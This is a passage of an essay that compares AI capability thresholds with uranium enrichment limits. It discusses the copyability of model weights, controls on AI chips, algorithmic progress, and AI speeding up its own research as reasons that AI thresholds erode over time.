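AI thresholds also lack a physical basis. The 20 percent line is a choice, but a regulator who wants to move it can look up how critical mass changes with enrichment. AI developers have to define their thresholds by comparison with people. An earlier Anthropic threshold referred to the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the current one refers to the pace of progress before AI contributed much. That pace will become harder to estimate as AI does more of the research, because nobody will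 be able to observe how fast the work would have gone without it.

A larger practical difference is that models can be copied. Every kilogram of weapon-grade uranium requires its own separative work, and inspectors can notice that a kilogram is missing. Model weights are a computer file, so a thief can take a copy and leave the original in place. Once one person has fine-tuned a model to do something dangerous, others can use the result without repeating the work. Hafstad's cap on quantity, which was meant to make uranium enriched up to 20 percent safe to export, has no counterpart for models because a thief needs only one copy.

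Controls on uranium have a counterpart in controls on AI chips, which are physical, scarce and countable. Limits on chips would resemble the limits on centrifuges in the Iran agreement, because they would restrict how quickly someone could improve a model or how many copies they could run. A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers has an advantage over a uranium exporter, because it can restrict or withdraw the model later. It permanently loses that advantage if it publishes the weights or someone steals them.

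Finally, in AI, the effort remaining beyond a threshold shrinks over time. Centrifuges have improved greatly since the 1940s, but enriching uranium from 20 to 90 percent still takes the same separative work for any given tails level. In AI, better algorithms reduce the computation that a task requires. Baker therefore wanted any limit on training computation to change as algorithms improved, and Belfield accepted that significant algorithmic advances would weaken the case for relying on such limits.

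AI can also contribute to those advances. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which more capable models do more of the research, which leads to still more capable models, but considers it an open question whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without more chips. Uranium has no such loop, since enriched uranium doesn't make centrifuges faster.

A model that was safely below a threshold in January may be within easy reach of it by December, even if its weights have not changed. Developers would need to retest old models as new methods appear. They would also need to decide, before publishing any weights, whether the margin will still be large enough several years later, because they cannot take a model back once its weights are public.
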